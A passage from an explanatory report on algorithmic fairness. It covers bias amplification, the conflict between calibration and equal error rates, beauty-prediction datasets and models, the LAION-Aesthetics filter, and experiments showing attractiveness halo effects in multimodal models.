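### Amplification

A model can also show a stronger pattern than its training data. Suppose 60% of the people in photographs of cooking are women, and a model can't make out the person's sex. It will be right most often if it always answers "woman", which is correct 60% of the time. Answering "woman" for a random 60% of photographs and "man" for the rest would be correct only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. Choosing the single most likely answer for each photograph therefore raises the share of women from 60% in the data to 100%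 in the model's answers.

The effect shrinks as the evidence in the image improves. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (2018) gives a formula for the best possible classifier when both classes follow bell curves. It depends on D, the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. For a class that makes up 60% of the data, the formula gives these results:

| Distance D | Share of cases the classifier assigns to the 60% class |
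| --- | --- |
| 0 (no evidence) | 100% |
| 0.5 | 80% |
| 1 | 68% |
| 2 | 62% |

Even a flawless classifier amplifies the skew in its training data when the evidence is weak. *Men Also Like Shopping* (2017) measured this effect in a model trained on MS-COCO, a large collection of labelled photographs. An object's gender skew was on average 3.6 percentage points higher in the model's predictions than in the training data, and 8.1 points higher for objects with a training skew above 70%.

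How much a model amplifies bias also depends on training choices. In controlled tests with artificial biases, *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022) found that models with too many adjustable parameters could amplify bias, and those with too few could amplify it even more. Amplification was heavy early in training when a person's group was easier to recognise than the correct answer. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), on automated scoring of students learning English, links amplification to under-representation. A model trained on few examples from these students can widen the gap in high scores already present in human marks.

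### Selection from the top

Small differences in average score become large differences in selection when few people are selected. If the scores of groups A and B follow bell curves of equal width, and B's average is 0.2 standard deviations below A's, the two curves overlap almost entirely.

| Share of A selected | Share of B selected | Impact ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 42% | 0.84 |
| 25% | 19% | 0.76 |
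| 10% | 6.9% | 0.69 |
| 1% | 0.58% | 0.58 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.50 |

The reason is the shape of the curve. If the groups are of equal size, there are e^(−0.2x − 0.02) Bs for every A at a score x standard deviations above A's average. That is 98 Bs per 100 As at A's average, 66 at two standard deviations above it and 54 at three. The same scores pass the four-fifths rule when the company selects half of A and fail it when the company selects less than about 36% of A, so an audit at one cut-off is weak evidence about another.

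The impact ratio can fall below 1 even when the two groups have the same average score. If B's scores have 90% of A's spread, the ratio is 1 when half are selected and 0.49 when 1% of A are. A calibrated model with less information about B should produce a narrower spread for B, because it has to keep its predictions closer to B's average. Barocas and Selbst's example of university reputation could work this way. Employers put great weight on reputation, although it gives little information about the skills of people in groups whose members rarely get into famous universities.

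### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

Repairing all of these mechanisms would still leave a mathematical problem. Let p be a group's base rate, the share of its members who really are positive, and let PPV (positive predictive value) be the share of the system's positive calls that are correct. In a prediction of reoffending, "positive" means that the person will reoffend. Out of N people, pN will, and the system correctly flags pN × (1 − FNR) of them, where FNR is the false negative rate. For each correct flag it makes (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the (1 − p)N people who will not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

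FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used this identity to show that if PPV is equal in two groups and p is not, the two error rates cannot both be equal. Take 1,000 people in each group, with PPV = 0.8 and FNR = 0.2 in both:

| | Group A (p = 0.5) | Group B (p = 0.2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Will reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 160 |
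| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| False positive rate | 100/500 = 20% | 40/800 = 5% |

An innocent member of A is four times as likely to be flagged as an innocent member of B. To lower A's false positive rate to 5% while keeping PPV at 0.8, the system would have to miss 80% of A's reoffenders. If it instead gave both groups false positive and false negative rates of 20%, it would flag 320 people in B, and only half of those flags would be correct, compared with 80% in A. B would also account for 39% of the flags but 29% of the reoffenders. *Affirmative Action vs. Affirmative Information* (2021) proves that when prediction is imperfect, equalizing error rates always over-selects the group with the lower base rate.

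This was behind the dispute over COMPAS. ProPublica correctly pointed to unequal error rates, and the tool's maker, Northpointe, correctly answered that PPV was equal. In the data that Chouldechova analysed, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If PPV and false negative rates were equal for both groups, those base rates alone would make the false positive rate for Black defendants 1.6 times the rate for white defendants.

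Equal PPV is not quite the same as calibration. A calibrated system with many score levels can have unequal PPVs if one group clusters just above the threshold and the other far above it. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, therefore proved the conflict for calibrated scores directly, and a short version of the argument fits in a few lines. If scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate p. Let x be the average score of its true negatives and y that of its true positives. Then

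p = (1 − p)x + py, so p(1 − y) = (1 − p)x

If fairness also requires x and y to be the same in both groups, then by this equation p/(1 − p) equals x/(1 − y) in both, so their base rates must be equal. The only exception is perfect prediction, where x = 0 and y = 1. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that even approximately satisfying the conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. The result applies to both human judges and software.

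Someone has to choose which fairness criterion a system should meet. A developer can equalise error rates by giving each group its own threshold, but then two people with the same score can get different decisions because of their group. In a simulation with base rates of 50% and 30%, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lowered the second group's threshold to 0.30, which brought its false positive rate to 26.9%, level with the first group's. The same work suggests choosing the criterion by use: equal false negative rates for a screening test that leads to a second look, equal false positive rates for detention, and calibration for a clinical score that a physician reads.

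*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) objects to using error rates as a goal. A false positive rate depends on who is assessed as well as on how the system treats them. If police began arresting another 500 people from group A who posed no risk and weren't flagged, A's rate would fall from 20% to 10%, and nobody would be better off. This is a serious objection to treating a gap in error rates as proof of discrimination. The paper also warns that calibration doesn't rule out discrimination. A lender could ignore individual differences within one group and give every member the group's average score. The scores would be calibrated, but if that average fell below the threshold for a loan, the lender would reject every creditworthy member of the group.

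### Real differences or past injustice

Base rates come from records, and people disagree about what the records represent. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) distinguishes the quality a decision-maker cares about, such as an applicant's ability, from the observed data, such as a test score. Nobody can observe that quality directly, so every fairness method relies on an assumption about how the data relate to it.

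One assumption, "what you see is what you get", is that the data accurately reflect the quality being judged, so it is fair to treat people with similar data similarly. The other, "we're all equal", is that the quality has the same distribution in every group, so any gap in the data comes from how the data were produced or measured. Under this assumption, the right goal is equal selection rates. But if the groups really differ, equalising selection rates penalises the group with more able applicants. If they don't, treating similar scores alike carries the distortion in the scores into the decisions. As an example of such distortion, Friedler and colleagues cite verbal questions in the SAT, a US college admissions test, which research suggests work differently for African-American students.

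"We're all equal" can also be read as a moral claim, which more data can't refute. Someone may accept that groups differ today in, say, school achievement, but hold that the differences come from circumstances outside people's control and shouldn't count against them.

In *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016), Barocas and Selbst mostly stress the injustice in the records, and argue that there is frequently no obvious way to adjust historical data to remove the effects of past discrimination. They add that a hostile workplace can make its minority employees perform worse. The performance records are then accurate, but the employer caused the difference they show.

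Several replies try to narrow the dispute. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) argues that the familiar opposition between fairness to individuals and fairness to groups is misguided, because either kind of measure can express either assumption. Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, propose a test that both camps could accept in principle: a model's gap between groups should be no larger than the true gap in the relevant quality. If everyone is equal, the true gap is zero and selection rates must match. If the records are accurate, equal error rates are enough, since

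gap in selection rates = (TPR − FPR) × gap in base rates

where TPR, the true positive rate, is 1 − FNR, and TPR − FPR is at most 1. With the numbers used above, a 30-point gap in base rates becomes an 18-point gap in flags. Equal PPV sets no such limit, which Yeom and Tschantz count against it.

They also think that neither pure assumption is likely to be true, and allow for intermediate ones. Someone who believes that biased recording accounts for 10 points of a 30-point gap would accept a gap of up to 20. Asking how much of the gap comes from bias is more useful than arguing over whether all or none of it does, although the true gap usually can't be measured. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* adds that calling data historically biased already takes a side, because under "what you see is what you get" the same differences count as legitimate.

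Evidence can address part of the disagreement. An employer that suspects its supervisors' ratings are biased can compare them with grades on work samples, given by someone who does not know whose work it is. Beauty scores cannot be checked this way because the panel's opinion is itself the target, so the remaining question is whether anyone should use the scores.

### Which fix addresses which mechanism

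| Mechanism | What can help | What doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Too few examples | More examples from the small group, extra weight on them, longer training | Relabelling the existing examples |
| Biased labels | Different raters, or an independent measure of the outcome | More labels from the same source |
| Choice of target | A target closer to the real aim | Better prediction of the old target |
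| Proxies | Altering the training data before fitting, or removing the strongest proxies | Deleting only race or age |
| Selective labels and feedback | Accepting some people whom the model would reject, or reweighting the records | Equalising rates among accepted people |
| Amplification | Keeping probabilities instead of single answers, or limiting the skew of the outputs | Adding inputs unrelated to the answer |
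| Selection from the top | Choosing a larger share, or using the score only as a pass mark | Checking the impact ratio at one cut-off |

Even the right fix can make predictions less accurate for one group. In the first example, counting each member of B nine times moves the prediction from 42 to 50. B's error falls from 18 points to 10, but A's rises from 2 to 10. A model that can fit the groups separately avoids this trade-off, but it needs enough data on B and may need information on who belongs to it.

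Learning about people whom the old policy rejected means accepting some of them despite the risk. Valdrighi and colleagues' method does this, and in partly simulated environments it was nearly as fair as a system that had everyone's true outcome. The employer or bank bears the losses from the extra mistakes. Reweighting past records costs less, but it can't help with kinds of applicants whom the old policy never accepted.

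*Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024) notes that removing amplification only brings a model back to the level of bias in its training data. If 60% of the cooks in the training photographs are women, a model with no amplification would still predict that 60% of cooks are women.

Some remedies lie outside the software. Barocas and Selbst point out that a hiring model treats working conditions as fixed, although the employer can change them. More training or a more family-friendly workplace could change who succeeds in the job, and the old records would then no longer predict success.

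## Measurements of beauty datasets, beauty predictors and aesthetic filters

Beauty prediction is a good place to check whether raters' tastes affect a model's scores through the labels, because researchers have published many of the photographs with their ratings. Measurements confirm that beauty predictors score some ethnic groups lower than others, but the order of the groups changes with the training data, and white faces don't always score highest. Some published statistics also overstate the gaps.

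### Training and scoring a beauty predictor

*SCUT-FBP5500* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2018) describes a standard dataset of the same name, with 5,500 rated frontal photographs of people aged 15 to 60: 2,000 Asian women, 2,000 Asian men, 750 white women and 750 white men. Sixty volunteers aged 18 to 27, whom the paper describes as Asian, scored the faces from 1 to 5. Each face's label is its average score.

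Liang and colleagues started with a neural network already trained to recognise everyday objects and adjusted it to predict the volunteers' average rating of each face. They trained it on 80% of the faces, tested it on the other 20%, and repeated this five times so that every face was tested once. The best network's predictions had a correlation of 0.90 with the average ratings and a typical (root mean square) error of 0.30 points. Individual volunteers' ratings mostly differed from the average by 0.6 to 0.7 points, so the network's predictions were typically closer to the average than a single volunteer's ratings were.

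A high correlation is weak evidence that a model scores a minority of the faces accurately. White faces make up 27% of the collection, and the ratings have a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. If a predictor matched every rating except that it scored each white face 0.3 points too low, its correlation with the ratings would still be about 0.98, assuming white and other faces have similar ratings. Its mean absolute error would be 0.08 points, lower than the best real network's 0.23.

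The volunteers rated the four groups separately, so a score of 4 for an Asian man may mean "attractive compared with the other Asian men". This makes the dataset a weak source on how people compare groups. Liang and colleagues report that volunteers consistently agreed more about Asian faces than about white ones. Their figures support this for men (an average correlation between raters of 0.78 against 0.74), but the values for women are practically the same.

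*MEBeauty* (Lebedeva, Guo and Ying, 2022) presents a more varied collection of about 2,550 photographs, scored from 1 to 10, of Black, Asian, white, Hispanic, Indian and Middle Eastern people. White people make up 38% of the faces and each of the other groups 12% to 14%, according to *Training AI Models for Aesthetic Facial Evaluation* (Kumar and Varshney, 2026), a review of beauty models for surgery.

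*Analysis of Bias in Deep Learning Facial Beauty Regressors* (Hamel and Busch, 2025) states that about 300 people rated each MEBeauty image, but the current release of the dataset lists 68,868 attractiveness ratings from 593 people, or about 28 per face. Different people rated different faces, and some rated more generously than others. The release now corrects for this, changing a face's score by up to 1.2 points. Such errors mostly cancel out over hundreds of faces, but they would distort a comparison between groups if generous raters had seen more faces from one group. The release gives no ethnicity or age for most raters, so it is hard to check whether they favoured people like themselves.

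### Do raters favour their own ethnic group?

In *Who Loves Virtue as much as He Loves Beauty*, Gerlach, Danner and colleagues (2020) showed students at a Chinese and a German university pairs of women's faces from the SCUT-FBP5500 dataset and asked which was more attractive. On average, the Chinese students rated Asian women higher, and the German students rated white women higher.

A larger study gives a more complicated answer. Voegeli, Schoop and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-cultural perception of female facial appearance*, photographed women aged 20 to 69 in five countries under identical conditions, without make-up and with their hair covered. In each country, 120 people then rated a selection from 180 of these faces on a scale from 0 to 100. Several of the researchers worked for a skin-care ingredients supplier or the maker of the imaging equipment, but the published tables are detailed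 enough for anyone to recalculate the averages. These are the means of the male and female raters' scores:

| Raters | Chinese faces | French faces | Indian faces | Japanese faces | South African faces |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese | 43 | 46 | 41 | 44 | 36 |
| French | 36 | 41 | 37 | 36 | 39 |
| Indian | 44 | 46 | 37 | 46 | 26 |
| Japanese | 36 | 46 | 40 | 38 | 38 |
| South African | 37 | 36 | 41 | 38 | 38 |

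Only the French raters scored their own group highest. Raters in China, India and Japan also scored the French faces highest, though in India the lead was tiny. After adjusting for how strict each country's raters were and how popular each group of faces was overall, raters scored their own group about 4 points higher in South Africa, 1 higher in China, no differently in France, 2 lower in Japan and 3 lower in India. These differences average to zero, so raters didn't generally favour their own group, although where they came from clearly affected their scores.

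Other studies also suggest that people do not always prefer faces of their own race. Burke, Nolan and colleagues (2013) found no strong own-race bias in judgements of European, East Asian and African faces. In *Let's put a smile on that face*, raters in Europe preferred European to Asian faces only when judging the opposite sex.

Raters can also disagree about individual faces within a group, which group averages do not show. *Cross-Cultural Agreement in Facial Attractiveness Preferences* compared African and Scottish raters, whose scores correlated at 0.75 for Scottish faces but only 0.49 for African faces. A developer who recruited only Scottish raters would therefore misjudge African raters' preferences more for African faces than for Scottish ones.

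Raters agree much more about age. Attractiveness ratings fell with age among all of Voegeli and colleagues' raters, and among both the Chinese and the German students. A predictor trained on such ratings will tend to score older people lower, even without an explicit age criterion like the one in Beauty.AI.

### Two networks tested on each other's faces

Hamel and Busch trained two networks of the same design, one on SCUT-FBP5500 and the other on MEBeauty. They converted all scores to a scale from 0 to 1 and tested each network on held-back faces from its own collection, then on the other collection. The typical error rose from 0.09 to 0.15 for the SCUT-trained network and from 0.11 to 0.17 for the MEBeauty-trained one. Each network had evidently learned some patterns specific to the photographs and raters in its own collection.

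The test of the SCUT-trained network on MEBeauty faces is the most informative because the network's scores can be compared with human ratings. Hamel and Busch published the network's average score and average error for each group, and subtracting the error from the score gives the average human rating.

| Group | Network's average | Human average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Middle Eastern | 0.66 | 0.59 |
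| White | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Hispanic | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Indian | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Asian | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Black | 0.56 | 0.52 |

Black faces had the lowest human ratings by a clear margin, and the network scored them higher than the raters did. The network ranked the groups in a different order, but the gap between the highest and lowest groups was about the same for the network (0.10) as for the raters (0.11). Hamel and Busch conclude that such models amplify social bias, but in this comparison the network did not widen the gap.

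In the reverse test, the MEBeauty-trained network gave Asian and white SCUT faces almost equal average scores, 0.593 and 0.588. SCUT's Asian volunteers had, if anything, scored white faces slightly higher, with averages of about 0.55 for white faces and 0.52 for Asian ones, although the separate rating sessions make that comparison unreliable.

Hamel and Busch then ran both networks on FairFace, a photo collection balanced across seven racial groups. They discarded photographs in which their software found no face, leaving 84,729.

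| Group | SCUT-trained network | MEBeauty-trained network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Middle Eastern | 0.500 | 0.555 |
| Indian | 0.493 | 0.550 |
| White | 0.479 | 0.556 |
| Hispanic | 0.479 | 0.548 |
| East Asian | 0.470 | 0.563 |
| Black | 0.460 | 0.525 |
| Southeast Asian | 0.455 | 0.547 |

The SCUT-trained network ranks White faces joint third, behind Middle Eastern and Indian faces, and the MEBeauty-trained network ranks them second, behind East Asian faces. The SCUT-trained network ranks East Asian faces fifth and Southeast Asian faces last, even though 73% of its training faces were Asian. The most consistent result in the table is the low ranking of Black faces, which come second to last with the SCUT-trained network and last with the MEBeauty-trained one.

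### Statistical significance and the size of a gap

Hamel and Busch tested all 21 possible pairs of the seven groups. Score distributions differed significantly in all but one pair for the SCUT-trained network and all but two for the MEBeauty-trained one. These results depend heavily on the number of photographs, so they are not by themselves strong evidence of severe bias.

They first compared all the groups at once with a Kruskal–Wallis test. The test puts every score in order, replaces it with its rank, and measures how far apart the groups' average ranks are. Its result, H, can be written as

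H = (n − 1) × (share of the variation in ranks that lies between groups)

where n is the number of faces. For the SCUT-trained network on FairFace, H was 1675.7, so the share is 1675.7/84,728, or about 2%. The other 98% of the variation is between people of the same race. The MEBeauty-trained network's share is also about 2%.

With seven groups, any H above 22.5 is significant at the 0.001 level. In a sample as large as FairFace, with 85,000 faces, a share of 0.03% is enough to reach that level. In a sample of 200 faces, a share of 2% would give an H of about 4, which is not significant at the usual 5% level. A p-value measures how surprising the data would be if the groups did not differ at all, so in a sample as large as FairFace even a trivial difference gives a very low p-value.

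The same arithmetic undermines the claim that bias was "exacerbated" on FairFace. H was 229 when the SCUT-trained network scored about 2,550 MEBeauty faces and 1675.7 when it scored FairFace. But the share of variation between groups fell from about 9% to 2%, and H grew only because FairFace had 33 times as many faces. Kumar and Varshney repeat the claim in their review as a warning for surgeons.

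A share of 2% may still be harmful. If the scores follow bell curves and the groups are of similar size, the MEBeauty-trained network places Black faces about 0.4 standard deviations below white ones. A cut-off that admits the top 10% of white faces would then admit fewer than 5% of Black faces, an impact ratio of about 0.46. The corresponding ratio for the SCUT-trained network is about 0.72, and both are below four-fifths. Hamel and Busch similarly defend their strict standard by arguing that slight disparities can have outsized effects on marginalised groups. This is a good reason to report the size of each gap and its effect at a realistic cut-off, since a p-value provides neither.

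FairFace contains no beauty ratings, so nobody can calculate the networks' errors on it. A low average for Black faces could mean that a network scores them lower than human raters would, or that it accurately predicts the ratings prejudiced people would give. The photographs may also differ between racial groups. FairFace includes young children and people over 70, whereas SCUT-FBP5500 covers ages 15 to 60, and Hamel and Busch did not break their results down by age or sex. A group with more elderly people could score lower for that reason alone.

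Averaging ratings of men's and women's faces together can also hide large racial gaps. In *A Facial Attractiveness Account of Gender Asymmetries in Interracial Marriage*, people rated 100 opposite-sex faces from each of three groups from 1 to 10. Among women's faces, Asian faces averaged 5.5, white faces 5.1 and Black faces 4.7. Among men's faces the order was reversed, with 5.0 for Black, 4.6 for white and 3.8 for Asian faces. The combined averages are 4.6 for Asian, 4.8 for white and 4.9 for Black faces, so an auditor who saw only those would conclude that race hardly affected the ratings.

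### Attempts to correct the scores

Several researchers have tried to build predictors without an ethnic bias. Danner, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *Ethically Aligned Deep Learning*, trained two networks on the same faces, one with ratings from Chinese students and the other with ratings from German students. Each network favoured the group that its raters had favoured, as expected if networks learn bias from their labels. They then trained a third network on features from the first two and on computer-generated faces of mixed appearance. They describe this as a way to eliminate bias but do not report how much bias remained. The paper's best-known result, a correlation of 0.96 with human ratings, measures the accuracy of a separate beauty predictor, AestheticNet.

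In a follow-up study, *Overcome Ethnic Discrimination with Unbiased Machine Learning for Facial Data Sets*, Danner, Hadžić and colleagues (2023) mixed the two sets of ratings in different proportions. An equal mix left a gap between the average scores of European and Asian faces. Counting each Chinese rating 1.9 times reduced it to about 5%, and the researchers concluded that the network could be considered unbiased.

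A little algebra shows what that weight means. Suppose German raters put European faces g points above Asian ones, Chinese raters put Asian faces c points above European ones, and each Chinese rating counts w times. The gap in the weighted average is

(g − w × c) ÷ (1 + w)

which is zero when w = g/c. If the network follows its labels, a weight of 1.9 means that the German raters' preference was about 1.9 times as strong as the Chinese raters'. Other raters or photographs would need a different weight. The method also works only because the two preferences point in opposite directions. Both sets of students gave older women lower ratings, and no weighting of the two can remove a preference they share. This matters for one of the uses that the paper proposes, which is to support recruitment.

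Boukhari (2025), in *FairViT-GAN*, set two networks against each other. One predicts beauty scores, and the other, called the adversary, tries to guess a person's ethnicity from the first network's embedding of the face. Training minimises

beauty error − 0.5 × adversary's error

so the first network does better when the adversary guesses badly. Boukhari reports that this cut the difference in average error between Asian and white faces from 0.035 points to 0.006, and that the adversary's accuracy fell from 91.5% to 52.1%, close to a coin toss.

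These results are hard to trust. The reported error is 0.211 for Asian faces and 0.217 for white ones, but 0.2094 for all faces together, and an overall average can't be lower than the averages of both its parts. The paper also lists the same results, to four decimal places, for three stripped-down versions of the model as for three other published models. The adversary's accuracy should be compared with about 73% rather than with a coin toss, because 73% of the faces in SCUT-FBP5500 are Asian and an adversary that always answered "Asian" would be right about that often.

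Even if the figures were right, they would measure only how closely the model matches its raters. If the raters are prejudiced, a model that copies their ratings equally well for both groups has an error gap of zero but is still biased.

In *Mitigating Bias in Facial Analysis Systems by Incorporating Label Diversity*, Kolling, Araujo and colleagues (2022) tried to depend less on raters by combining a model trained on human judgements of celebrities with models trained on three geometric rules: facial symmetry, the golden ratio and a set of Renaissance proportions. The combination narrowed the gap in false negative rates between groups with little loss of accuracy.

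Being consistent doesn't make the geometric rules neutral. Kumar and Varshney cite many studies in which the golden ratio and classical proportions failed to capture attractiveness in diverse populations. They also cite a study of 1,550 faces from ten populations that found no significant link between symmetry and attractiveness. Kolling and colleagues also had to set limits on how far an attractive face could depart from each ideal, and they chose limits that made the two classes as equal in size as possible.

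### Models for aesthetic surgery

A biased attractiveness score could do more damage when surgeons use it than in a selfie app. Kumar and Varshney describe models that rate attractiveness, help plan operations and simulate how a patient will look afterwards. They note that no standardised, validated model for judging faces in this setting exists yet, so their concern is mostly about what could happen if clinics adopt current models.

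The main complaint about the training data is that it leaves out many likely patients, because older people and non-white people are under-represented. SCUT-FBP5500 has no faces older than 60, and the Chicago Face Database, another common source, has only 597 faces, none older than 65. Most faces in SCUT-FBP5500 are Asian and the rest are white, so the non-white people it leaves out are those who are not Asian. The people who rated its faces were all under 28, which is a second problem for older patients.

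Kumar and Varshney also point to models that treat ordinary ethnic features as flaws, for example by marking the broader nasal bridges common in Arab populations for "correction". Yet many patients ask surgeons to avoid a "westernised" look, and patients tend to be more satisfied when the surgeon preserves their ethnic features. A simulator could also change a patient's apparent ethnicity in the predicted image, and an audit of numerical scores would miss that change.

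The review's proposed remedies include more varied photographs and raters, training methods that reduce bias, and monitoring after release. It acknowledges that most of the training methods come from face recognition and that nobody has validated them for judging beauty. Its choice of fairness measure is less convincing. When equal average scores conflict with equal accuracy across ethnic groups, the review favors equal accuracy, because a model that assesses a group's features incorrectly can't serve patients from that group. But accuracy here means agreement with human ratings, and the review also warns that raters apply their own cultural standards, which balanced sets of photographs don't remove.

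### The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor

Developers also use aesthetic predictors to choose training images for other AI systems. LAION, a non-profit organisation, collected 5.86 billion images with captions from the web. Its founder, Christoph Schuhmann, built the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor to find the attractive ones. The predictor scores whole images rather than faces. It turns each image into an embedding and uses that to estimate how much people would like the image on a scale from 1 to 10. About 1.2 billion images with English captions scored at least 4.5, and about 625,000 scored at least 6.5. Stability AI trained the earliest versions of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on images selected in this way.

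Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, traced where the predictor's ratings came from. About 60% of its training images were photographs from an English-language photography contest site, where members gave each one about 200 votes between 2002 and 2012. Another 34% were AI-generated pictures rated by 294 enthusiasts, the 50 most active of whom supplied 87% of the ratings. Eighteen volunteers rated the remaining 6%, which LAION collected to teach the predictor about text in images. Most images in these last two sets had a rating from only one person.

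The documentation for the AI-generated set warns that its raters were largely Western, educated and interested in technology. Schuhmann chose the predictor's design and the balance of the three sets by looking at the results and following what he called his "subjective taste". He expected others to improve on the predictor, but LAION had released no replacement by January 2026.

To see what the filter favoured, Taylor and colleagues compared the captions of images that scored at least 6.5 with those of the whole 1.2 billion. They used pointwise mutual information, which is

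log (how often a word occurs among the selected images ÷ how often it occurs in all of them)

A positive value means that the filter favours images with that word in their captions, and a negative value means that it tends to remove them. "Woman" and "women" had the highest value of all the identity terms and appeared in 15,706 selected captions. The filter tended to remove images whose captions mentioned men or LGBTQ+ people. It favoured captions that mentioned Hindus, Buddhists or Christians over those that mentioned Jews or Muslims.

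Captions that mentioned Asian or African people did better than those that mentioned European, Caucasian or Latino people. This might mean that the predictor favors pictures of Asian and African people, but Taylor and colleagues suggest that caption writers often mention race only when the subject isn't white, so the captions of most pictures of white people would not contain any of these words. "White" is also a poor search term because it describes things like walls and wedding dresses.

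Terms with the same relative value can differ greatly in how often they appear. "White" and "Latino" (with its variants) both had a value of −0.95, but "White" appeared in 9,617 selected captions and "Latino" in 26. "Gay" appeared in 102 and "non-binary" in none. At the 6.5 threshold, the filter keeps only about one in 2,000 of the 1.2 billion images, so even small differences in average score could have large effects on who is left. The audit didn't measure the race, age or attractiveness of the people in the pictures, and it can't establish how much the filter shaped the faces that image generators produce.

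Taylor and colleagues also ran the predictor on 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Only 177 scored at least 6.5. These are some of the departments:

| Department | Images | Scored at least 6.5 | Median score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 35 | 5.73 |
| Asian Art | 30,597 | 60 | 4.93 |
| The American Wing | 12,292 | 49 | 4.86 |
| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 37,709 | 1 | 4.72 |
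| Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 0 | 4.71 |
| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 0 | 4.56 |
| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 0 | 4.29 |

All the known artists among the top scorers were Western or Japanese, and two Japanese printmakers, Hokusai and Hiroshige, account for 55 of the 177 images. Taylor and colleagues see an "imperial gaze" in these results, meaning that the predictor scores art by white Western taste. They allow that part of the pattern may come from a preference for flat, realistic pictures over objects. That part seems large, since the table shows that European sculpture and decorative arts have almost the same median score as the art of Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania, and Greek and Roman art scores lowest of all. A fairer test would compare works of the same medium.

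A second collection, of 81,444 mostly Western artworks, supports the explanation based on realism. Portraits, landscapes and cityscapes make up 39% of the collection but 73% of the images that scored at least 6.5. The predictor scored 208 of the 214 pictures by Edouard Cortès, who painted street scenes, at 6.5 or higher, but only one of Picasso's 762. Taylor and colleagues conclude that the predictor would be better described as a measure of photorealism. They suggest that developers state which visual qualities they are selecting for, and don't recommend replacing the predictor with a better universal beauty score.

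## Experiments on attractiveness in image generators and multimodal models

Researchers use the term "algorithmic lookism" for when an automated system treats people differently because of their looks. Beauty predictors are built to score looks, but looks should matter much less when someone asks a general-purpose model whether a stranger is trustworthy, or asks an image generator for a portrait of an intelligent woman. To test for algorithmic lookism, researchers change a person's looks, or one word in a prompt, and measure what else changes.

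### The attractiveness halo effect in people

The attractiveness halo effect is the tendency to credit attractive people with unrelated good traits. The classic study is *What is beautiful is good* (1972), by Karen Dion, Ellen Berscheid and Elaine Walster. *Beauty and the Bias* (2025), by Gulati, D'Incà and colleagues, cites it among studies in which people judged attractive individuals to be more intelligent and more successful in life. It also cites later research linking good looks to higher salaries and more lenient court sentences.

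Comparing attractive and unattractive people makes it hard to isolate the effect of attractiveness, because they may differ in other ways. The 2024 experiment *What is beautiful is still good* avoided this problem by having people rate photographs of the same individuals with and without a beauty filter, software that retouches selfies. The filtered versions got higher ratings for attractiveness, intelligence, trustworthiness, sociability and happiness. Among the filtered photographs, differences in attractiveness had less effect on ratings of intelligence.

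According to *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (Doh, Gulati and colleagues, 2026), there is limited evidence that attractive people are more intelligent or trustworthy. Even if they were, the filter experiment could still reveal errors in ratings, because a filter changes the photograph but not the person. If two photographs of the same person get different intelligence ratings, at least one rating is wrong.

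### The beauty-filter experiment on seven models

Gulati and colleagues gave the same photographs to seven multimodal models, which are language models that take images as well as text. The photographs showed 462 people, each with and without the filter. Of these people, 300 came from a collection with six racial groups of similar ages, and 162 from a collection with three age groups but no racial diversity. Everyone had a neutral expression, the same clothing and a plain background. Human raters had found 96.1% of the faces more attractive after filtering and none less attractive.

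The researchers wrote 91 questions, each with two possible answers. Thirty-nine questions were about jobs (doctor or nurse), 41 about traits (confident or insecure) and 11 about circumstances (home owner or renter). The models had to reply with only a letter.

Language models often favour an answer because of its position in the prompt. To cancel this out, the researchers put each question in four different orders and ran each order three times. A model's score for a photograph is

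φ = number of times it chose the stereotyped answer ÷ 12

In the 33 questions that pair a good trait with a bad one, the good trait counts as the "stereotyped" answer. A model that always replied "(a)" would score 0.5 for every photograph, so that tendency can't create a gap in scores between filtered and unfiltered faces. The experiment used about seven million prompts.

The paper's abstract gives the share of scenarios in which attractiveness affected answers as 86.2%, and the share of relevant scenarios that showed a halo as 94.8%. Its results section gives 83.8% and 92.6%, which match the averages of the seven models' results. In a few cases, the filter made the answers less flattering, the opposite of a halo. If these are not counted as halos, a halo appeared in 210 of the 231 combinations of model and trait, or 91%. The conclusion is the same with any of these figures.

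They count how many questions showed a statistically significant difference, however, and a significant difference can be small. The paper's appendix lists the average scores, which are more informative. These are the averages over all seven models for eight of the traits:

| Answer chosen | Original photographs | Filtered photographs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confident, not insecure | 45% | 80% |
| Chic, not outdated | 38% | 66% |
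| Happy, not sad | 13% | 34% |
| Friendly, not hostile | 60% | 80% |
| Trustworthy, not untrustworthy | 63% | 79% |
| Thoughtful, not rushed | 74% | 81% |
| Peaceful, not controversial | 67% | 71% |
| Obedient, not unruly | 61% | 61% |

"Chic" partly describes someone's looks, so a change in that score is weak evidence of a halo effect. The 16-point rise for "trustworthy" is much stronger evidence. Results for "honest" against "sleazy" were mixed. The filter raised the score from 79% to 90% in one model, Pixtral, and lowered it from 84% to 82% in another, DeepSeek.

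Sex also affected the answers in 76% of the scenarios, age in 69% and race in 62%. The answers differed between men and women in 93% of the questions about jobs with a gender stereotype, and every difference followed the stereotype. Race made a difference in only 36% of the questions about jobs with a racial stereotype, but 93% of those differences followed the stereotype. The models were least likely to choose "immigrant" or "foreign" for white people and most likely to choose them for Indian people.

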